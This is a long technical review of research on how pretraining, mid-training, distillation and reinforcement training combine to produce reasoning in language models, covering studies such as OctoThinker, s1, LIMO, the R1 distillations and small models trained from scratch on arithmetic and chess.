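Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B were first trained with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH problems. Qwen's correct answers gradually became longer, and its scores rose on every test. Llama learned to start with an answer box and then repeat itself until it reached the token limit. Its scores barely improved, and on GSM8K they fell.

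The team then gave copies of Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different collections of mathematical web pages. These copies scored fairly similarly before reinforcement training. Afterward, the copies trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of pages cleaned up by a language model, improved substantially, while a copy trained on FineMath-4plus gained little and repeated itself as the original Llama had. In a longer mid-training run, checkpoints at 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement training, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better afterward. A base model's scores therefore do not always reflect improvements that matter for later training.

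The final OctoThinker models trained on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical web text, then on 20 billion that included worked solutions. The combined 220 billion tokens are about 2.4% of the 9 trillion in Llama's original pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter version trained on long solutions rose from 7.4% to 25.8% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement training. After reinforcement training, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

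This model also learned from reasoning models, since 30% of its last 20 billion tokens were long solutions, many of them copied from DeepSeek's models. The 20-billion-token experiments with web pages avoid that problem, and reinforcement worked better after that training too. Long solutions improved results after reinforcement but made the training unstable until the team changed the prompt and raised the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

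### Training on eight problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) learned more about Llama's weakness by weakening the training signal. They trained models on as few as eight problems, on problems with wrong answer keys, and on the models' own majority votes.

Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept earning higher rewards for 302 steps while its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, although the team had expected that their range might be too narrow. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's reasoning didn't support many of its correct answers. Llama seems to have memorised the eight answers without learning how to reach them.

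In mathematics and science, Qwen also maintained its gains with up to 70% of the answer keys wrong, whereas Llama deteriorated at 50%. The clip cannot explain this difference, because Rahman and colleagues updated the model only once for each batch of answers, so $\rho$ was always 1 and the clip never took effect. Qwen probably learned from the remaining correct keys.

The team then tried to repair the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. They continued its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with long chains of thought, or did both. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on the same problems with only the final solutions. They then gave every copy reinforcement training with each of the three kinds of poor signal.

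| Llama's preparation | Eight problems | Majority vote | 70% wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions only | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| Mathematical text + final solutions | little or no gain | little or no gain | modest gain |
| Chains of thought | modest gain | modest gain | little or no gain |
| Mathematical text + chains of thought | largest gain | largest gain | largest gain |

Rahman and colleagues' results support the claim that continued pretraining, combined with chains of thought, made Llama behave like Qwen. They make the broader claim that continued pretraining did this, but without chains of thought, 52 billion tokens of mathematics had very little effect. The study didn't test mathematical text without any fine-tuning, because Llama's base model could not reliably follow the answer format.

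In *OctoThinker*, by contrast, web pages were enough to make reinforcement work, because the study used thousands of problems with correct answers. Llama therefore had many more chances to discover useful reasoning and less opportunity to memorise. In both studies, as in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, a form of imitation allowed Llama to gain from a reinforcement stage that had previously done little for it.

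### When the whole gain exceeds the sum of its parts

These experiments make it possible to be more precise about the problem of dividing credit. Let $s_{00}$ be a model's score with neither mid-training nor reinforcement, $s_{10}$ its score with mid-training alone, $s_{01}$ its score with reinforcement alone and $s_{11}$ its score with both. The interaction is the gain from both together minus the two separate gains:

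$$I=(s_{11}-s_{00})-(s_{10}-s_{00})-(s_{01}-s_{00})=(s_{11}-s_{10})-(s_{01}-s_{00}).$$

The right-hand side is what reinforcement adds after mid-training minus what it adds without mid-training. If reinforcement adds more after mid-training, $I$ is positive and the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains.

*PRISM* (2026) compares all four combinations of mid-training and reinforcement across several model families, using average scores on six tests. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement then added another 8 to 12. Reinforcement without mid-training was much less effective, and most models' AIME scores stayed near zero. The approximate ranges below, in percent, are based on these gains.

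| | Without reinforcement | With reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Without mid-training | under 12 | under 24 |
| With mid-training | about 20–30 | 29–42 |

The ranges cover different models, so they show the direction of the interaction better than its size. The study of GRPO's length bias gives a clearer figure for its small Llama model. Reinforcement training raised the model's score by 3.5 points without further mathematical pretraining and by about 20 points after it. The interaction is therefore about 16.5 points, which are credited to whichever training we count second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing joint gains, would split them equally, but nothing in the experiment makes that division more correct than the others.

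Two kinds of training can show a positive interaction even if each multiplies the success rate by the same factor with or without the other. Suppose a model solves 2% of problems, mid-training triples its success rate and reinforcement doubles it, in either order. The model scores 6% with mid-training alone, 4% with reinforcement alone and 12% with both. The joint gain is 10 points, although the separate gains add up to only 6. Some of the interaction in *PRISM* could arise this way. The repetitive answers from the Llama model without mid-training in *OctoThinker* are better evidence that reinforcement depends on mid-training, because reinforcement hardly worked on that model.

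Stronger pretraining can also reduce the gain from reinforcement when a test is easy enough for reinforcement to make up for weaker pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on about a trillion more tokens of mathematics than Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Rahman and colleagues' runs on eight problems, reinforcement added 29.7 points to the mathematical model's MATH-500 score and at least 32 to the general model's. On AIME 2024, it added 7.3 points to the mathematical model's score and 1.0 to the general model's. The general model's large gain on MATH-500 probably includes learning to present its answers properly, since it scored 3% at the start of Rulin Shao's experiments. The AIME difference is about two questions, and some of that exam may have been in Qwen's training data. Still, mathematical pretraining should matter most on problems that a weaker base model almost never solves, because reinforcement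 then has almost no correct answers to reward.

Most published comparisons implicitly attribute the interaction between pretraining and reinforcement to only one of them. Developers usually apply reinforcement last, so a table of scores after each stage counts the whole interaction as a gain from reinforcement. For example, R1-Zero's 62-point rise on AIME 2024 includes whatever DeepSeek-V3's pretraining did to make that rise possible. Experiments that change the pretraining text and keep the reinforcement fixed count the interaction as an effect of the text, as in NVIDIA's 33-point gap on AIME 2024 between models with and without early reasoning examples.

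*PRISM* reports that adding science to a mid-training mixture of mathematics and code raised the gains on GPQA Diamond during reinforcement training by 17 to 28 points. Most of that improvement would appear in the scores only after reinforcement training, although the change in mid-training data caused it.

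## Copying the reasoning of stronger models: s1, LIMO and the R1 distillations

In the Llama experiments, imitation prepared a model for reinforcement training. In early 2025, two teams showed that imitation can also replace that training when there is already a reasoning model to copy. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model already trained to follow instructions, on at most a thousand long solutions. Its AIME 2024 score rose by 23 points in one study and 47 in the other.

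### A thousand copied solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already solve. From the remaining 24,496 they chose 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring questions with long solutions. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions to the chosen questions were correct, according to a language-model grader. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason, much as Llama had learned useful habits from wrong Countdown solutions.

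The team also lengthened the model's thinking with budget forcing. When the model produces the marker that ends its chain of thought, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes finds a mistake. This raised the AIME score by another 7 points before the gains levelled off. Taking a vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen model scored lower than s1.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered tens of millions of problems down to 2,125 that a Qwen mathematics model failed to solve in four attempts and that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B solved only one to three times in 32. Three reasoning models, including R1, wrote solutions to the remaining problems. A simple program scored each solution by its length and by how often it used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and the team trained on the 800 highest-scoring solutions.

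| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the s1 team | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, tested by the LIMO team | – | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| LIMO | 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 70.7 |

The teams' scores for the same original model differ by 10 points on AIME, or three questions, so the table is a poor guide to which method is better. Qwen2.5's training data also probably included much of MATH-500 and some of AIME 2024. The best evidence that the gains are real comes from AIME 2025, which took place after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. An earlier LIMO model, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6% on that exam, according to the project's code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without long reasoning, scored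 25.0% in MathArena's tests.

LIMO's 23-point gain on GPQA is surprising because its training examples were all mathematics problems. Eight hundred of those can't teach a model much chemistry, so most of the gain would have to come from better use of what the model already knew. But the size of the gain is doubtful, because the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation had a thousand times as many examples and scored only 62.1% on the same benchmark.

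### How many examples a model needs

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained on other selections from their collection, allowing each model about 30,000 tokens of thinking.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly across fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all the criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
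| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Careful selection seems to matter much more on AIME than on the easier MATH problems. The model trained on the thousand selected examples did about as well as the one trained on the full collection, and its training took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. But with only 30 AIME questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one.

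In LIMO's experiments, training on more examples raised the AIME 2024 score from 57.5% with 400 examples to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The first few hundred examples brought most of the gain. Harder problems also helped. Training on 500 R1 solutions to AIME problems gave a score of 51.5%, about 16 points higher than training on 500 R1 solutions to easy MATH problems.

The kind of solution mattered even more. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 100,000 problems with conventional short solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that 20 long solutions from a reasoning model were enough to make a base model start exploring and checking its work. Solutions written by people did not have this effect, even after several rounds of revision, and neither did ordinary model-written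 solutions to which another model had added moments of reflection.

Results this good from so few examples suggest that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that pretraining had exposed it to large amounts of reasoning and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) treats the s1 result as showing that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained weights. That is plausible, but s1 and LIMO both started from an instruction-tuned model, so some of the ability could have come from Alibaba's earlier fine-tuning.

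Ye and colleagues tested the role of the starting model by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 800 examples. This older model is the same size but was pretrained on less high-quality mathematics and code. It reached only 9.2% on AIME 2024 and 65.2% on MATH-500. The paper does not report its scores before fine-tuning, so its gain is unknown, but the examples did not make it a strong reasoner. Size also mattered, since the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 2.5% on AIME after the same training.

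Weaker models can make up much of this difference with more examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on the 800,000 examples it had used for Dev3. The smallest, built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. Llama-3.1-8B reached 50.4%, close to the 55.5% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although Llama models had gained much less than Qwen from reinforcement. A base model pretrained on many worked solutions may therefore need only a few hundred more, because most of its imitative training is already done. Describing s1 as a model that learned to reason from 1,000 examples leaves out that earlier training.

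### Distillation against reinforcement on one base

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. One model went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement training on mathematics, code and science, writing over 5 million answers of its own. The other was trained to copy the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement. The tests used to compare them included LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems.

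| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote over 64 answers | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME. But the distilled copy was trained on solutions from a model that had 20 times as many parameters and had already been through reinforcement training, while the other copy had to find every solution itself. The result is good evidence that a small model should be trained to copy a strong teacher if one is available, but it is little evidence of which method teaches more from the same information.

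*DeReason* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which imitation and reinforcement used the same problems and the teacher was only moderately capable. Imitation still did better on general science, where a small base model struggled to find good solutions on its own. On hard enough problems, reinforcement could take the model beyond what the teacher's solutions offered. *LIMR* (2025) found that reinforcement on 1,389 well-chosen problems worked at least as well as on the full set of 8,523, and that reinforcement can be a better choice than imitation for small models with little data.

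On AIME 2024, the student models in these studies scored below their best teachers. s1 reached 56.7%, against 60.0% for Gemini, and the best R1 distillation reached 72.6%, against 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek's team concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement training.

### Counting different solutions

The two methods also seem to change a model in different ways. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) compared existing models trained from the same Qwen base models. The researchers drew 256 answers to each problem, grouped answers with similar text, and counted the groups of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for the 1.5-billion-parameter models.

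| Model | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement only | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Distillation only | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Distillation added correct lines of reasoning but left most of the incorrect ones in place, whereas reinforcement removed many of the incorrect ones. This would help explain why reinforced models lose their lead over base models when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem, and why developers often distil first and reinforce afterward.

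The number of groups increased after distillation partly because a model that is right more often has more correct answers to sort, and so tends to have more groups. The decrease after reinforcement training of the base model is stronger evidence, because the trained model produced fewer groups despite being right more often. The grouping also depends on shared strings of characters, so two answers that use the same method in different words can count as two solutions.

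The team then looked at individual steps. They sorted the sentences from all the answers into 2,000 types and ranked the types by how often each model used them. The frequency $X$ falls roughly exponentially with the rank $R$:

$$\log_{10}X(R)\approx\alpha-\beta R.$$

A larger $\beta$ means the model relies more heavily on a few types of step. Reinforcement made $\beta$ about 2.5 times as large, and distillation cut it to about a third. If $\beta$ were 0.01 in the base model, a type 100 places down the ranking would be a tenth as common as the most common type. The same drop would occur after 40 places in the reinforced model and 300 in the distilled one. Distilled models write longer answers, which would spread their sentences over more types even if their reasoning were no more varied.

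Matsutani and colleagues did not match the training data across models, so some of the contrast may come from the problems the models trained on. But they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on a small model they fine-tuned on an updated version of the s1 data.

### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to sort each reasoning model's internal activity into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they searched for a vector that would make the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

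They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model runs alongside. Wherever the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determines which vector to add. If the hybrid performs almost as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and mainly lacked a sense of when to use them. The measure is

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{s_{\text{hybrid}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{reasoning}}-s_{\text{base}}}.$$

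The table shows MATH-500 scores for three reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero had only reinforcement training, while QwQ-32B was first fine-tuned on reasoning examples and then given reinforcement training.

| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
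| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for four reinforced models and 11% for four distilled ones. For the reinforced models, the team had to steer only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. In two of the reinforced pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, compared with 20% to 28% when the team picked the kind of step at random. Random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model.

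Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement has better support, because the reinforced hybrids work. The evidence on distillation is that the team's method failed with distilled models, and the team acknowledges that the method may just be bad at finding vectors for them. Some of the distilled models' scores also look too high. The team gives the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation 93.4% on MATH-500, while DeepSeek measured 83.9%. Using DeepSeek's figure would raise the recovered share only from 6% to 9%, so the discrepancy can't explain the difference between reinforcement and distillation.

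Whether distillation installs new steps may depend on the amount of training. The 1,000 examples used for s1 seem too few to teach new steps, but Venhoff and colleagues studied models trained on 800,000, which leaves much more room to learn something new. They did not test s1 or LIMO. Their method also recovered more of the gap for the larger distilled models, as we would expect if larger base models already have more of the teacher's steps. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also argues that a teacher's solutions can add new elements of reasoning, which later reinforcement can explore. However, fine-tuning can overwrite earlier skills, while GRPO changes the parameters more mildly, according to the literature summary in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026).

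### Who gets the credit

LIMO gained 47 points on AIME 2024 from next-token prediction. But the models that wrote its training solutions had been trained partly with reinforcement, and one of them also helped select the problems. The R1 distillations also learned from a model trained with reinforcement, and s1 probably did too. The gains can reasonably be credited either to next-token prediction, which produced them directly, or to reinforcement, which helped train the models being copied.

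One way to assign credit is to look only at the student's own training, which gives all 47 points to imitation. In practical terms, this means that once other reasoning models exist, a strong base model and a modest number of good solutions can be enough to build a new one. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) adds theoretical support. It proves, for a simplified task that requires backtracking, that a student fine-tuned on the reasoning of a model trained by reinforcement solves the task about as efficiently as that teacher, avoiding an exponential increase in the computation needed for each answer.

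The other way is to ask where the solutions came from, which matters for explaining why scores across the field rose when they did. To answer that, we would need to know what the same student would have scored after copying the best solutions available without reinforcement. LIMO's comparison with 100,000 conventional solutions comes closest, and the model trained on those did worse than before fine-tuning. On this evidence, the whole gain depended on reinforcement. The comparison is unfavorable to copying, because nobody wrote those solutions to demonstrate long reasoning. But the failed attempts to write such demonstrations by hand suggest that they would have been hard to get without reinforcement. DeepSeek's team also says that long chains of thought would have remained largely unexplored without it.

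Training s1 took 7 GPU-hours, but that figure excludes all the compute Google used to develop Gemini. Similarly, the compute used to fine-tune the six distilled models excludes the reinforcement training that produced R1.

The solutions trace back to reinforcement training, but they also depended on imitation, because R1-Zero's search relied on DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Smaller models that might not have found these solutions alone then learned them by imitation.

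## Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, chess and mathematics

s1, LIMO and the R1 distillations all started from Alibaba or Meta models whose pretraining text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much those models already knew about reasoning. Several teams have avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. They choose or generate every document, so they know exactly what a model has read before reinforcement begins. They can also pretrain several copies that differ in one ingredient and give them all the same reinforcement, which would be far too expensive with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. If the copies then score very differently, the ingredient is almost certainly the cause.

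### Arithmetic problems with a known number of steps

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on word problems generated by a program. The program starts with a dependency graph, which links each quantity to the quantities needed to calculate it, and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. One problem asks how many high schools a city named Evervale has. Each row of this table is a point in that problem's graph, and the middle column lists the points that lead to it.

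| Quantity | Depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Westhaven high schools | – | 3 |
| Westhaven medical schools | – | 2 |
| Westhaven elementary schools | Westhaven high schools | 3 |
| All Westhaven schools | Westhaven high, medical and elementary schools | 8 |
| Brightford medical schools | All Westhaven schools | 8 |
| Evervale medical schools | Brightford medical schools | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| Evervale high schools | – | x |
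| Evervale elementary schools | Evervale high schools, Westhaven medical schools | x + 2 |
| All Evervale schools | Evervale high, elementary and medical schools | 2x + 18 |

The problem also states that Evervale has 22 schools, so x is 2. The team measures difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, counting each link in the graph as one. This example has 11 operations.

The program has the graph, so it can check every step of a solution. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so the lucky guesses that complicated the sampling experiments on AIME don't count.

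The team pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then trained separate copies with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from different ranges of difficulty.

Reinforcement on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42 points. No stage of training had included problems with 15 to 20 operations, so this is expansion in the usual sense. On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement raised pass@1, but no run raised pass@128.

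Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement training expands what a model can do only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but still within reach. Rewards soon stopped rising when the team trained on problems with 7 to 10 operations or with 17 to 20.

We would expect this from GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The team recommends choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves.

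They also suggest that their result explains why Yue and colleagues found no expansion on mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining already covers well. This is probably only part of the explanation. The small model's pass@128 on familiar problems was already close to 100%, so it had little room to rise. Yue and colleagues' base model had a pass@256 below 70% on new competition problems, and reinforcement still didn't raise it. Their training problems may have been the wrong difficulty for the model, or the run may have been too short.

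### How much exposure reinforcement needs

The same team tested how much pretraining data on a subject a model needs before reinforcement training can improve its reasoning there. They pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus a small share of school problems with only two operations. They then ran reinforcement training on equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

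When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text, reinforcement did not teach the model to solve longer ones. When they made up 1%, the model learned to solve school problems with up to 20 operations, and its pass@128 was up to 60 points higher. It had learned long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems and needed only basic familiarity with schools to apply them to school problems.

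The 1% threshold does not hold in general. In another experiment, school problems again made up only 0.1% of the text but ranged from 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement training then improved the model's results on school problems even when it used only zoo problems. A mix that included harder school problems apparently helped more than the same number of very easy ones.

In the 1% experiment, the pretraining text contained no long school problems, and the model could solve them only after reinforcement training. But the gain also depended on 100 million tokens of two-step school problems, which look almost useless by themselves.

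The team also varied the share of pretraining problems that came from the top of the 2-to-10-operation range, then gave every copy of the model reinforcement training on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Copies that saw more hard problems in pretraining scored better both before and after reinforcement. Reinforcement added the most when hard problems made up a fifth of the pretraining text, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by over 22 points. With a larger share, it added less because pretraining had already produced more of the improvement.

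### Mid-training and reinforcement at equal cost

Mid-training made Llama respond much better to reinforcement, but it also used extra computation. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training at equal cost, converting reinforcement into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}}\approx\tfrac{5}{3}\,N\,r\,L.$$

Here $N$ is the number of problems, $r$ is the number of attempts at each and $L$ is the maximum length in tokens. The factor of 5/3 accounts for generating each answer and scoring it with a reference copy of the model before the usual training update. For example, 102,400 problems with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each take as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens.

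Mid-training used worked solutions to problems that mostly had 11 to 14 operations, and reinforcement used the same mixture of problems. Pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when 80% of the computation went to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, the best split was 20% mid-training and 80% reinforcement. In the paper's main comparison, a combination of the two beat reinforcement alone by 10.8 points on these harder problems.

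That advantage depends on the token budget and the measure. With a budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement alone gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems. The comparison also favours mid-training because the program automatically supplies a perfect solution to every problem. Developers working on hard mathematics often have only the final answer, which is enough for reinforcement but not for imitation.

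### Combining skills learned separately

The arithmetic model had already seen chains of up to ten operations in pretraining, so reinforcement only had to extend them. Two other studies tested whether reinforcement can teach a model to chain skills it has practised only one at a time. They started from existing models but used invented skills, which the models could not have learned in pretraining.

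In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of functions that transform strings of letters and have uninformative names such as func_16. A blog post about the study, with the same title (2025), gives the example of predicting func_2(func_16(x), 3) for the string "tiheass". If func_16 reversed a string and func_2 repeated it a given number of times, the model would have to work out "ssaehit" and then write it three times.

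The model first learned each function from its definition, by fine-tuning on its own correct answers. The team then removed the definitions and trained it with GRPO. The model learned to combine functions when this training used pairs, but not when it used single functions. Training on pairs also raised the success rate on chains of three functions from near zero to about 30%, and on chains of four to 15%. The skill carried over to the number puzzle Countdown if the model had learned the puzzle's basic operations.

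Given enough attempts, the model before reinforcement training matched the reinforced model on single functions and narrowed the gap on pairs, much as base models had in Yue and colleagues' tests. The reinforced model kept its lead on longer chains. A test of mostly easy problems can therefore miss an expansion in ability that would be obvious on harder ones.

Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to the same pairs, but this did not help with longer chains. That is surprising, since such fine-tuning pushes a model in much the same direction as reinforcement. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compared the two methods on another task, and its results may explain why. The fine-tuned model learned many shortcuts, many of them invalid, while the model trained with reinforcement concentrated on valid procedures that it could reuse.

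In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single steps and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The steps came from four invented systems of algebra. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model adds movements forward and back. FWD(ad) means forward 3 and BACK(ef) means back 33, so their sum is back 30, written BACK(ec).

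After 100 steps of GRPO, the models solved 22.6% of the multi-step problems that they had failed in all 128 attempts before training. The team counted a problem as solved if the success rate reached 12.5%, and the average success rate on the solved problems was about 60%. The team attributes the change to the multiplication of success rates described earlier. The product of the measured success rates for the individual steps correlated with success on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

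The team calls this a new capability, but it is also consistent with sharpening because, as with *ProRL*'s results, a model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered, while the Qwen models mostly avoided such losses.

These results seem to conflict, since practice on single steps was enough for Wang and colleagues' models but not for Yuan and colleagues' model. It was also insufficient in *OMEGA* (2025), where reinforcement training on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but almost every model then failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on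 separate skills mostly doesn't improve performance on combined tasks.

The most likely explanation is that a model needs both reliable steps and a way to combine them. Wang and colleagues' instruction-tuned models already had a method for adding up a row of terms, so they mainly lacked reliability. When a task requires a less familiar combination of skills, more practice on the separate skills doesn't teach the model how to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), a review of this research, describes a similar division in mathematics. Reinforcement mostly makes a model better at carrying out solutions it can already plan, and weak planning limits how many new problems it can solve.

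It is less clear whether reinforcement can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement on chains of three to five parts helped considerably if the fine-tuning examples had included some two-part chains. Without those examples it did not help, although the model could solve each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Their Llama model had probably been trained on a lot of code, in which nested functions are common, so it may have had some ability to combine functions before reinforcement.

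The length of the training problems also matters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement training directly on chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. Fine-tuning on worked combinations beforehand brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement then raised it to about 50%. Chains of four were apparently too hard to start with, whereas Yuan and colleagues started with pairs. This fits the edge-of-competence condition.

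### A law for pretraining and reinforcement in chess

The arithmetic experiments identify conditions under which reinforcement works, but not how its results depend on the amount of pretraining. Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues measured that dependence using chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Each chess position has a limited number of legal moves, and a strong chess program can judge each one.

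One team pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games played on Lichess, using up to about 52 billion tokens. The training data contained no ordinary language, and the vocabulary has only 81 tokens, with four tokens to a move. The team then fine-tuned the models on chains of thought, each listing possible continuations followed by the one a chess program rated best. Finally, it trained them on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding them only if every move was right. To prevent contamination, the team removed every game that included a position used in the puzzles.

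Thirty-six combinations of model size and pretraining length, each followed by reinforcement, produced this law:

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C-20),\qquad f(L)=0.031+129.85\,e^{-12.85L}.$$

$R$ is pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and $L$ is the model's pretraining loss on games it has not seen. $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the reinforcement compute, measured in operations. At $C=10^{20}$ the second term is zero, so the predicted score is $f(L)$. The function $g$ gives the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in $C$.

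The paper also fits a curve to the scores before reinforcement, which makes it possible to compare two models with different losses.

| Pretraining loss | Score before reinforcement | Score at $C=10^{20}$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 7% | 16% | 9 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The better-pretrained model is 3 points ahead before reinforcement and 8 points ahead afterward, so the interaction, as defined in the section on Qwen and Llama, is about 5 points. But the better-pretrained model's score is about 1.5 times the other's both before and after reinforcement, so the interaction could arise because pretraining and reinforcement each multiply the success rate independently.

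The other half of the law is better evidence that pretraining makes reinforcement training more effective. More pretraining tokens make $g$ larger, so scores rise faster during reinforcement. Ten times more tokens add roughly 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement compute, so a gain of 5 points would become nearly 7. Model size has a smaller effect on $g$.

Shen and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to all the runs but one and predicting the one left out. The typical error was about 2 points. When they left out all the runs at the largest of the four model sizes, 680 million parameters, the error for those runs rose to nearly 5 points. The law also describes only the middle of the reinforcement curve.

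Pretraining loss predicted scores after reinforcement better than scores before it. The loss is an average over every move in a large collection of games, so it can reflect improvements too small or too general to affect a puzzle score. This finding may help explain why two Llama checkpoints in the *OctoThinker* experiments scored about the same before reinforcement but differently after it.

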